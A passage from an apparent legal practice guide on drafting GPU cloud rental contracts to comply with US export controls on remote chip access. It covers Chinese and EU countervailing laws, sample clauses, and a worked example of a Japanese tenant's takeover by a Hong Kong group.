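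Smith justified the cut-off by saying that Microsoft's standard terms forbid using its technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, but he did not quote the clause. He said Microsoft had not looked at the ministry's content, and that its reviewers had used Microsoft's business records, such as accounts, internal documents, emails and messages between staff. He also credited the Guardian with information that Microsoft could not obtain itself because of its privacy commitments to customers.

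Microsoft could therefore enforce a restriction on use without auditing the customer, but it needed information from journalists with sources inside the unit. From its billing records, Microsoft could tell that the ministry stored a great deal of data in the Netherlands, but not that the data were phone calls. A GPU provider has the same problem identifying a tenant's hidden owner. Without an audit right or a press investigation of the tenant, it may never confirm its suspicions.

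Staff communications are an underrated source of information about tenants. An engineer who helps a tenant set up a cluster may exchange messages about what the tenant wants to train, and a salesperson may know who really negotiated the price. The provider can search these records without the tenant's permission, although privacy and employment law may limit how it does so. BIS can treat what employees wrote as evidence of the provider's knowledge, so a provider that finds a worrying message cannot safely ignore it.

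The ministry did not publicly contest the cut-off in court, so no judge tested whether Microsoft's evidence was sufficient.

### What a GPU contract can take from these cases

The Israeli unit had seven weeks between the first article and the cut-off. The Guardian reported that the unit moved the recordings, as much as 8,000 terabytes, out of the Dutch data centre within days of publication. A GPU tenant with the same warning could finish training a model and take it elsewhere. The provider therefore needs a right to block access to the chips first and explain afterwards, ideally the same day. The explanation should name the rule and the suspected facts, and list the documents that would resolve the matter. SAP cited an "export issue", which gave Nayara almost nothing to answer, and did not identify the EU regulation in detail until an email on 2 September.

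Microsoft switched off individual subscriptions for the Israeli ministry, but Nayara lost its email along with other services. Under § 744.24, the provider usually has to stop only the use of advanced chips, or only the part above the threshold. It can keep providing ordinary storage, account access and technical support for moving data. Treasury sanctions may require it to stop all of these, so the contract should base the extent of a suspension on the rule that prompted it.

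**Return of data.** Copying takes time. Over a connection of 100 gigabits per second, 8,000 terabytes would take more than a week:

8,000 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second = 640,000 seconds, or about 7.4 days

A clause that gives a suspended tenant three days to collect its files may therefore be useless to a tenant with a large dataset. The provider can allow access to storage for a fixed period and extend that period if its own network limits the transfer speed. It should make an exception for data that it must preserve as evidence or may not lawfully release, such as model weights that a licence condition restricts.

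Microsoft only had to match a name and address to know that the EU had listed Nayara. A tenant's ultimate parent is harder to identify, so a provider should save its allocation records, login data, ownership documents and questions to the tenant as they stood on the day of the decision, because a court will ask what the provider knew then.

Nayara got Microsoft's services back in about eight days but waited almost 14 months for an order against SAP. Renting 1,000 H100s at $2 per GPU-hour costs $384,000 for eight days and about $20 million for 14 months. A contract should require the provider to review a suspension by a set date and restore access once the tenant has disproved the suspicion. It also has to cover what happens to the chips during the suspension, because a provider that rents them to someone else after a week may be unable to obey an order to restore the service. The provider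 could hold the chips during the review and afterwards offer equivalent chips or a refund.

### Chinese laws against foreign restrictions

A provider that cuts off a Chinese customer may face claims under China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 as well as for breach of contract. The law forbids organisations and individuals to carry out, or help carry out, a foreign country's "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens and organisations. Under Article 12, a Chinese company harmed by a violation can sue in a Chinese court to stop the conduct and claim damages. Regulations of March 2025 also let officials summon a company that implements such measures and order it to change its conduct.

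Chinese law does not specify whether § 744.24 is such a measure. A Chinese tenant would point out that the rule applies to it because of where its headquarters are, and China's Commerce Ministry has already threatened countermeasures over the rule. In the earlier example, the tenant could claim the extra $8.8 million that replacement chips cost it over two years. The risk of such a claim is most serious for a provider with offices, staff or bank accounts in China. A Malaysian company with none of these could lose a lawsuit in Shanghai but have little there for the tenant to seize.

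China's blocking rules, which the Commerce Ministry issued in January 2021, cover foreign laws that stop Chinese companies from doing normal business with companies in a third country. Tencent's rental of American chips in Japan fits this description quite closely. The ministry can order companies not to recognise or comply with a particular foreign measure. A company can apply for an exemption, but if it complies without one, those it harms can sue for compensation.

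The ministry issued no such order for five years, then issued its first in May 2026, against US sanctions on five Chinese oil refiners. It has issued none against § 744.24, but providers can no longer treat the rules as a formality. China's revised Foreign Trade Law, in force since 1 March 2026, also lets the government restrict trade with foreign companies that break off normal dealings with Chinese ones. In April the State Council, China's cabinet, added regulations that allow penalties for companies that help enforce what it considers improper foreign jurisdiction.

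A European case suggests that a provider cannot fully protect itself from these laws by ending a contract without giving a reason. The EU's blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with certain US sanctions on Cuba and Iran. In 2018, soon after the US reimposed sanctions on Bank Melli Iran, Telekom Deutschland ended its phone and internet contracts with the bank's German branch and gave no reason. The EU Court of Justice held in 2021 that a company may normally do this. But if the evidence suggests that the company was complying with a blocked US law, it must prove that it had another reason, and a court may annul the termination if it fails to do so.

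The EU statute does not list the US chip controls, so a European provider may follow § 744.24 without breaking the statute. A Chinese court could still reason the same way about an unexplained termination a week after BIS published a rule. The provider has a sounder reason for cutting off a tenant if its contracts require every tenant, Chinese or not, to document its ownership and allow the provider to suspend those that refuse. This protects the provider only if it enforces the requirement against its other tenants too.

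### European rules on switching and unfair terms

The EU Data Act also gives cloud customers a right to move to another provider or to their own machines. A contract may require at most two months' notice of a switch. The old provider then normally has up to 30 days to complete the transfer, or up to seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible. During the transfer, it must keep the service running and help the customer leave. The customer then has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data.

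These periods can run past an export-control deadline. Suppose a Beijing-owned company in Amsterdam rents 1,000 H100s and asks to switch on 5 December 2026. With the full two months' notice and a 30-day transfer, it would leave around 7 March 2027, after the 17 February deadline for existing services. Two months is the maximum notice period for the customer, so the contract can set a shorter one.

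It is less clear whether the customer can use a switching request to delay a cut-off the provider has already announced. The Act gives customers a right to leave and does not expressly remove the provider's rights to suspend or terminate. But the duty to maintain the service during a switch has no exception for US export law. A careful clause would let the customer copy its data and settings throughout the switching period while the advanced chips stay off. The provider can argue that this preserves the purpose of the switching right, although a court might hold that "the service" includes the chips.

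From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching, including for data transfer. The Act still allows a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early, so switching does not by itself release a take-or-pay customer from its remaining payments. Services built mostly to one customer's specifications are exempt from the ban on charges but not from the rules on notice and data retrieval. A provider might again argue that a reserved cluster falls outside the Act altogether.

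The Act's rules on unfair terms apply between businesses when one side imposed a term that the other tried and failed to negotiate. They cover terms on access to data, and on liability and termination in connection with data-related duties. The Act presumes a term unfair if it lets the party that imposed it end the contract at unreasonably short notice, given how easily the customer could find a comparable service and how much the customer would lose. It makes an exception for "serious grounds". A provider has a better chance of relying on that exception if the contract names the grounds, such as a licence requirement or a refusal to disclose the ultimate parent, than if it allows immediate termination at will.

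Under the list, a term is also presumed unfair if it stops the customer from getting a copy of its data within a reasonable period after termination. A term is always unfair if it gives the provider the exclusive right to interpret the contract, so it is risky to write that the provider's view of the customer's ownership is final. "Reasonably determines" is safer because a court can review the decision. The provider also cannot exclude liability for its own gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. An unfair term does not bind the customer, but the rest of the contract normally stays in force.

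### Governing law and arbitration

A provider can reduce some of these risks by choosing which law governs the contract. If it is New York law, US regulations are part of the law that the judge or arbitrator applies, and the provider can rely on them much more easily than SAP India could rely on EU sanctions. English law, a common choice in Asia, helps less. English courts excuse a party from acts that are illegal where it must perform them, and a provider with chips in Johor performs in Malaysia, so it still needs an express clause on US export law.

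A choice-of-law clause does not override rules that a country treats as mandatory. The parties cannot contract out of the Data Act's test for unfair terms, and a Chinese court is unlikely to disregard the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law just because the contract is governed by New York law.

Arbitration gives both sides a neutral forum and keeps technical evidence about chips and ownership private, but local courts can still hear urgent disputes. Nayara's petition against Microsoft depended on an arbitration agreement, yet Nayara had Microsoft before a Delhi judge within two days. A provider can agree to an emergency arbitrator, who can hear urgent requests before the full tribunal is formed, but the customer may still prefer a judge in its own city.

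Some countries also let sanctioned companies ignore an arbitration clause. SCC Online's *Russia's Lugovoy Law Bombay High Court* describes a Russian law that gives Russian courts exclusive power over sanctions disputes, even if the parties agreed to arbitrate abroad. EuroChem, a Russian fertiliser maker, used it against Tecnimont, an Italian engineering company whose project in Russia had stopped because of EU sanctions. Joshi reports in *Bombay High Court dismisses EuroChem appeal in ₹19,500-crore Tecnimont dispute* that a Moscow court awarded EuroChem about $1.9 billion, although an arbitration was already under way in London.

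EuroChem then tried to collect in India. In June 2026 a judge declined to freeze Tecnimont's assets there, according to Bar and Bench's *Bombay High Court refuses to freeze Tecnimont assets*, and EuroChem lost its appeal. The arbitration clause did not prevent a judgment in Moscow, but it may have helped Tecnimont resist that judgment elsewhere. A provider sued in Shanghai might also be able to protect its assets in Singapore or London, but not those it keeps in China.

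A sanctioned customer may also put pressure on a provider by means outside the contract. *Sanctions 2026* (Mehrotra, Agrawal and Goel, 2026) reports that an Indian chemicals trader under US sanctions filed insolvency applications against Indian affiliates of American companies in early 2026. Creditors in India can file such applications over unpaid debts, and a tenant waiting for a refund of a large prepayment is a creditor. If sanctions prevent the provider from paying, the contract should require it to hold the money in a blocked account until payment is lawful, so that the tenant has less reason to treat the delay as a default.

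## A set of clauses tested on one customer

SAP's contract with Nayara referred to foreign export law but did not plainly let SAP stop the service. A provider can avoid that problem with clauses that state each of its powers explicitly and support one another. The sample clauses below illustrate how this could work. They are not legal advice, and a lawyer would have to adapt them to the governing law, the chips and the customer.

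The invented contract is between a Japanese GPU provider and a Tokyo company that trains models for industrial robots. From 1 January 2027, the company rents 400 B200s for 36 months at $3 per GPU-hour, about $31.5 million in total. Of these chips, 240 are in Osaka and 160 are near Tokyo. The two sites count as linked data centres because one scheduling program assigns the company's jobs to both. New York law governs the contract.

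Law firms recommended many of these terms before the November rule. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* advises operators that house their tenants' GPUs to obtain indemnities, audit rights, periodic recertification, a right to terminate and promises to obey US law. Most of these terms also suit a provider that owns the GPUs.

No US rule prescribes the wording of an ordinary rental contract. In the headings below, "required" means that a rule in force obliges the provider to do what the clause is for. "Implied" means that the provider would struggle to obey a rule without the clause. "Prudent" means that the clause mainly protects the provider's money or evidence.

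### The clauses

In the samples, "Export Law" means the EAR and US sanctions, including rules that bind only the provider or its suppliers. "Restricted Company" means a D:5 or Macau company. The definition should name Hong Kong, because a Japanese customer may not know that US export controls treat it as part of China.

#### Ownership and end use (required)

> Customer states that it is not a Restricted Company, and that Schedule 1 lists every owner of 10% or more of its shares and every owner from Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, however small its shareholding. Customer will use the Service only to train and run models for industrial robots. It will confirm these statements every six months and correct them within one business day if they become untrue.

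The first sentence supports the ownership checks that the Bureau of Industry and Security requires under the November rule. The six-monthly confirmation follows the advice in WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) to build export-control checks into the whole "customer life cycle".

The schedule should also identify owners on the Entity List. Greenberg Traurig says that list extends to subsidiaries under a 50% rule, but BIS has suspended the rule until 10 January 2027, nine days after this rental begins. A publicly traded customer will object that it cannot identify every small shareholder. The provider can limit the promise to owners the customer knows of or could find through reasonable enquiries.

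#### Notice of a change of control (implied)

> Customer will notify Provider at least 30 days before any person gains control of Customer, or within one business day of learning of the change if earlier notice was unlawful or impossible. The notice will name the buyer, its ultimate parent and the headquarters of each.

The provider needs to know about a takeover of the customer before the sale is complete, because a licence requirement can start on the day of completion. But takeover talks are usually secret, and an early leak can break stock-market rules. The customer may agree to notify one named compliance officer, who must not tell the provider's sales staff. The contract's definition of "control" should include the power to appoint most of the directors, which a buyer can sometimes get with less than half the shares.

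#### Approval of end users and resale (implied)

> Customer will not give anyone else access to the GPUs, or to virtual machines that run on them, without Provider's written consent. Each request will state the user's headquarters, ultimate parent, purpose and maximum number of chips. Provider will answer within five business days.

Section 744.24 covers indirect access, so the provider needs to check more than the company that signed the contract. For H200s sent to China, the provider also needs this clause to keep out the remote users that the January rule bars.

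The robot company also runs an online service for factories, and it can't ask for consent each time a factory signs up. The provider can waive the consent requirement for users who only send requests to a finished product and cannot run their own software. The provider should still require consent if the robot company runs a product entirely for one Chinese company, because the computing power is then arguably "for" that company.

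#### Capacity cap (implied)

> If Customer becomes a Restricted Company, it may use no more than 328 GPUs at once across all linked sites. Provider may lower that number or separate the sites if Export Law requires it. Customer pays only for the GPUs it can use, and may leave on 30 days' notice if it loses more than 15% of them for over 30 days.

The cap equals 41 servers of eight chips, the most that fit under the rule's threshold of 12 million TPP. The cap is based on the provider having no other D:5 or Macau customers at these sites. If the provider signs one, and the rule adds all such customers together, the robot company could lose chips because of the new customer's contract. The robot company may therefore ask the provider to reserve the whole allowance for it. The provider would then need a licence to accept almost any other Chinese customer there.

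#### Right to refuse orders (implied)

> Provider may refuse an order, option or renewal if it reasonably believes that filling it would require a licence Provider does not hold. A refusal is not a breach and does not affect GPUs already in service.

This clause matters even below 12 million TPP, because the older control on chips for D:5 and Macau companies has no such threshold. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) places that control in § 744.23(a)(3). If the provider imports even one new server specifically for a Chinese-owned customer, BIS could argue that the supplier needed a licence. A customer that paid for an option to expand will reasonably want its money back if the provider refuses the expansion.

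#### Immediate suspension (implied or prudent)

> Provider may immediately suspend access to all or part of the Service if it reasonably suspects that continued access would breach Export Law, or that someone is using the GPUs without Provider's consent. Within 24 hours, Provider will give its reasons and list the documents that would resolve the matter, unless the law forbids this. It will review the suspension every five business days. Provider's right to suspend access prevails over every other term of this agreement.

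The rule implies this power once the provider has knowledge. Suspending on weaker evidence is a precaution that the rule does not imply, but it gives the provider time to investigate. This lower standard may also become more useful if Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act. The bill's definition of remote access, as quoted by Latham & Watkins, includes access on a "reckless, or negligent basis".

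The last sentence guards against a conflicting term like the one in SAP's contract. The customer mainly fears that the provider will stop a training run because of a rumour, or because another tenant has offered more for the chips.

#### Termination (prudent)

> Provider may end all or part of the Service on written notice if Export Law forbids it, if BIS refuses or withdraws a licence it needs, or if Customer gives false information or fails to answer a question about ownership or use within ten business days. Provider may also end it on 30 days' notice if continuing would expose Provider to export restrictions on its own supply of chips.

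Suspension is enough to stop a violation, but termination lets the provider rent the chips to someone else. The clause's second sentence covers threats like the one BIS made to data centres that miss the February 2027 deadline, where the service may still be lawful. A customer will object that it bears a loss so that the provider can grow. The provider could agree to use this power only after a written warning from BIS or a published rule, and to pay for moving the customer's data.

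#### Records and audit (partly required)

> Customer will keep records of its owners, its end users and their logins for five years, and produce them within five business days of a request. Provider, an independent auditor or a US government official may inspect those records and the servers, but not training data, model weights or source code.

The five-year period matches the provider's own record-keeping duty under the EAR. The provider's rights to see the customer's records and to audit it depend on the contract, unless a licence or the validated data centre programme imposes its own conditions. Latham & Watkins suggests that companies track who uses cloud resources through location and IP screening, identity management and audit logs, and an inspector could examine the resulting records. The customer may worry most about inspectors entering its server cages. Greenberg Traurig warns operators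 to consider who has physical access during repairs and government visits, so both sides have a reason to want escorts and a visitor log.

#### Usage reports and consent to disclosure (prudent)

> By the tenth day of each month, Customer will report its ultimate parent, its end users and any capacity elsewhere that it combines with the Service. Customer consents to Provider giving BIS that report and the number, type, location and hours of use of the GPUs, including in a licence application. Customer understands that BIS may share this information with other US agencies and with Congress.

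The report fills the gaps in the provider's billing records, and the consent keeps a confidentiality clause from blocking a licence application. A Japanese company may dislike sending business information to a foreign government every month. If BIS has not asked for regular reports, the provider can keep the reports and send them to BIS only with an application, in answer to a question or after a warning sign.

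#### Flow-down (implied)

> Before giving anyone access, Customer will obtain that person's written agreement to terms at least as strict as these export-control terms, including this one. Provider may enforce those terms directly.

The robot company doesn't resell capacity, so this clause has no effect until the company wants to share the cluster with partners. It will not want to negotiate a long American contract with each one, so the provider can supply a two-page form that covers ownership, permitted use, records, suspension and consent.

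#### Refunds, liability and data return (prudent)

> If the Service ends because of Customer's breach or a change in its ownership, Customer owes the remaining fees, less what Provider earns or could reasonably earn from the GPUs. If the Service ends because of a new law, neither side owes future fees and Provider refunds any unused prepayment. Provider is not liable for a suspension it imposes reasonably and in good faith. Customer will cover losses caused by its false information. Customer may copy its data for 30 days after access to the GPUs ends, unless the law forbids it.

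Greenberg Traurig prefers a clause that makes all remaining rent due at once after a breach. The sample also credits the next tenant's rent against that amount, as CoreWeave's contract with Meta does. The indemnity for false information could be worth a lot, since the firm puts the maximum civil penalty at the greater of about $370,000 per violation and twice the transaction's value. But a court may refuse to make the customer pay a fine for the provider's own misconduct.

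The parties will dispute the words "a change in its ownership". The robot company can argue that its shareholders sold their shares and the company itself did nothing wrong. The provider can reply that it did nothing at all, and that the buyer knew or could have learned about a published rule and could have paid less for the company.

#### Survival (implied)

> The duties on records, audit, disclosure, payment and data return continue for five years after this agreement ends. During that time, Customer will correct any false statement it discovers.

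BIS may open an investigation long after the customer has left. A provider subject to US sanctions rules should consider a ten-year period, because the Treasury now requires companies to keep sanctions records for that long. The customer can reasonably ask for the audit right to end sooner, perhaps after two years, while still keeping the records for the full period.

### The sale to a Hong Kong group

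For its first seven months, the rental needs no licence under § 744.24 because the customer and its parent are Japanese. In month 8, a group headquartered in Hong Kong buys all the customer's shares. The 400 chips have a combined TPP of 14.4 million, so the service will exceed the threshold when the sale is complete.

#### Days 1 to 14: notice, checks and a licence application

On 20 July 2027 (day 1), the customer tells the provider's compliance officer that the sale will close on 19 August. The provider asks for the buyer's ownership chart, company-register extracts, plans for the cluster and the names of any military customers it has. On day 5, the customer tries to exercise an option for 40 more B200s, and the provider refuses.

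The customer's documents arrive on day 8. By day 10, the provider has checked the US restricted-party lists and found no match for the ultimate parent. The provider also collects the seller's export certification and the chips' classification, as Greenberg Traurig advises operators to do, because BIS may ask how the chips reached Japan.

On day 11 the two companies discuss how to continue. They could separate the sites, which would leave 8.6 million TPP in Osaka and 5.8 million near Tokyo. Under the definition of linked data centres that Morrison Foerster describe, the provider would have to give each site its own scheduling program, stop copying data between the sites, and rely on the customer not to reconnect them with its own software.

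The customer prefers to keep one cluster, so it accepts the smaller number of chips for now and asks the provider to seek a licence for all 400. The provider applies on day 14 and tells BIS that only the customer's staff in Japan will use the chips. Since BIS can take 90 days or more, the companies cannot expect an answer before the sale.

#### Days 30 and 31: the reduction

On the evening of 18 August, the provider switches off nine servers near Tokyo. The customer keeps 328 chips, and its daily rent falls from $28,800 to $23,616. The provider rents the other 72 chips to a Korean company by the month, so that it can offer them to the customer again if BIS grants the licence.

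When the sale is complete the next day, the service totals 11.8 million TPP, and one more server would put it over the limit.

BIS's May 2026 assurance to genuine data centre operators also covers servicing, but only "until further notice", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). If a B200 fails, the provider can replace it from its existing spares, but the supplier may need a licence if the provider orders a new chip specifically for this customer.

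#### Days 45 to 53: suspension, audit and report

On 2 September, the provider notices connections from Shenzhen to the servers. The customer runs its own software on bare metal, so the provider cannot see which accounts are involved. That afternoon, the provider blocks outside access to all 41 servers and asks the customer for login records, the name of the users' employer and a description of the users' work. The running job continues, but nobody can retrieve its results.

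On day 46, the customer replies that its new parent company asked it to let engineers from a sister company test some software. The provider tells BIS the same day that its application is no longer accurate.

From day 49 to day 52, an outside auditor checks the server logs and the sister company's ownership documents. It finds that 12 engineers used at most 40 chips to test software for robot arms, and it finds no military customers. The engineers used chips that already counted towards the 328, so the total never exceeded the threshold. But the customer broke its promise not to share access.

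On day 53, the provider restores service for the Tokyo staff. It will admit the sister company only after that company signs the flow-down terms and the provider approves it as an end user. The customer's monthly report, also due on day 53, lists the new parent, the 328 chips and the Shenzhen engineers. The customer still owes about $189,000 in rent for the eight-day suspension because its own breach caused it. The contract should state that rent continues in this case, since the capacity clause otherwise makes the customer pay only for chips it can use.

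#### Day 102 and after: exit

BIS refuses the licence for all 400 chips on 29 October. The customer could stay with 328, but its next model needs the full cluster. It has been without 18% of its chips for more than 30 days, so it gives notice on 1 November and leaves on 1 December.

About $18.0 million in rent remains for the last 25 months. If the provider needs two months to find new tenants and then rents out the 328 chips at $2.70 an hour each, it earns about $14.9 million, and the customer owes the difference of about $3.1 million. The customer would owe nothing if the contract treated the takeover like a new law. The customer can copy its data until the end of December, and both companies keep their records until December 2032.

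### Removing one clause at a time

The table shows the same contract with one clause removed at a time and the other eleven left in place. For the termination clause, the customer is also assumed to have lied about its parent company, because otherwise it would leave before the provider needed the clause.

| Clause removed | What fails |
|---|---|
| Ownership and end use | The provider has no agreed ownership list to compare with the buyer's documents, and the customer can change its work from robots to surveillance without breaking a promise about use |
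| Change of control | The customer need not correct its ownership statement until the day after the sale, so all 400 chips have already served a Hong Kong-owned company without a licence |
| End users and resale | The provider can still suspend access because it has not approved the Shenzhen engineers, but the customer can say that it never agreed to ask |
| Capacity cap | The provider can suspend 72 chips temporarily, but the customer keeps its right to them, so the provider cannot safely rent them to the Korean company |
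| Refusal of orders | The customer demands the 40 optional chips, which would raise the reduced cluster to 13.2 million TPP |
| Suspension | The Shenzhen engineers keep their access while the auditor works |
| Termination | The provider can suspend the customer but not replace it, and could lose up to $28,800 a day if the customer cannot pay |
| Records and audit | The provider must either believe the customer's account of the Shenzhen work or keep the cluster off |
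| Reports and consent | A confidentiality clause may block the licence application, and the provider may not learn what else the customer has connected to the cluster |
| Flow-down | The provider can approve the sister company, but has no direct claim against it if it lets a third company in |
| Refunds, liability and data return | The parties dispute who bears the $3.1 million loss, and the customer may lose its unfinished models |
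| Survival | BIS asks about the Shenzhen logins in 2029, after the customer has deleted the records |

The lack of a notice clause is the most harmful gap, because the provider cannot undo even a day of unlicensed service. The provider may have a defence if it did not know of the sale, unless newspapers had reported it. Greenberg Traurig advises operators to review press statements for signs that customers are using services in ways that contradict their certifications. A provider that does this may learn of a takeover without a notice clause, but probably not if the takeover was kept private.

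Some of the other clauses can partly replace each other. If the contract has no cap, for example, the provider might use partial termination to take back the 72 chips. The customer would argue that export law forbids only service above the threshold and that the provider should wait for BIS's decision. A cap avoids that argument because both sides agreed on the number before any dispute.

### What the customer should ask for

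The provider wrote the sample clauses to protect itself, but a robot company that spends more than $10 million a year on chips has enough bargaining power to obtain some protections too. Latham & Watkins also suggest that cloud users make contingency plans for losing access while a licence application is pending.

#### Limits on the provider's discretion

"Reasonably suspects" lets the provider act on fairly thin evidence. A customer might ask it to suspend only after a government order, as OpenAI largely obtained from CoreWeave, but a provider subject to § 744.24 should refuse, because BIS may never send one. The parties could settle on this:

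> Provider may suspend only if its compliance officer reasonably believes, from specific facts recorded at the time, that continuing may breach Export Law or that an unapproved person is using the GPUs. Provider will suspend only as much of the Service as those facts justify. It will not rent the suspended GPUs to anyone else during the first 30 days.

The connections from Shenzhen would still meet this test. The 30-day hold would prevent the provider from inventing a suspicion so that it could rent the chips to a better-paying tenant. The hold would cost the provider up to $708,000 in rent for 328 chips if the customer proved blameless, so the provider may offer 14 days instead.

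#### A chance to answer

The customer will want to explain itself before it loses access. The provider can agree when a short delay is unlikely to lead to a violation:

> Provider will give Customer 24 hours to answer before suspending the Service, unless Provider reasonably believes the delay could allow a breach of Export Law or loss of evidence. If Provider suspends first, Customer may answer at any time. Provider will restore access within 12 hours of receiving documents that resolve the matter.

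In the example, the customer could have removed the Shenzhen accounts within a day and kept its Tokyo staff working during the audit. The provider would have accepted some risk, since it did not yet know who the engineers were. It could have reduced that risk by blocking the Shenzhen addresses immediately and giving the customer 24 hours before blocking everyone else, though the engineers might have connected through another country.

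#### Narrower audits

An open-ended audit right can tie up the customer's engineers and give a commercial rival a view of its business. It can ask for a limit on routine audits without limiting the provider's response to a warning sign:

> Provider may audit once a year on 20 business days' notice, and at other times on one business day's notice if it states a specific reason. An independent auditor will examine only ownership documents, end-user records, login records and the GPUs, and will send its report to both parties. These limits do not apply to an inspection that Export Law or a licence requires.

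The auditor could start work on day 49 under this wording, because the Shenzhen connections are a specific reason. The customer may also ask the provider to pay for any audit that finds no significant breach. The provider can accept that for routine audits, but it should resist paying for one that the customer caused by withholding information.

#### Trade secrets

The sample audit clause already excludes training data, model weights and source code. The customer may still worry about the reports, because the number of chips and the dates of a training run can reveal when it plans to release a product. It could propose this:

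> Provider will give BIS no more information than the disclosure clause allows or the law requires, and will mark Customer's information as confidential. Provider will send Customer a copy of each disclosure unless the law forbids it. Provider will use the information only for export-control compliance, and will not give it to its sales staff.

The Export Control Reform Act generally protects licence information from public release, but details of H200 licences have been published, so the provider cannot promise secrecy. It can still agree not to volunteer more than BIS needs, for example by describing the work as "training models for industrial robots" without naming the product.

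#### Replacement capacity

The customer can also ask for somewhere else to work when a licence is refused or delayed:

> If Customer loses GPUs without having breached this agreement, and Provider has equivalent GPUs available at a site where Export Law permits the Service, Provider will offer them at the same price. Customer will not connect the replacement GPUs to its other GPUs without Provider's consent.

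For the robot company, this could mean 72 B200s in Virginia, outside the reach of § 744.24. The ban on connecting them to the chips in Japan is a precaution, because BIS might count all 400 together if they worked as one system, which would put the company back above the threshold in Osaka. The company could still use the Virginia chips for separate experiments, but not as part of the single large cluster it needs for its next model.
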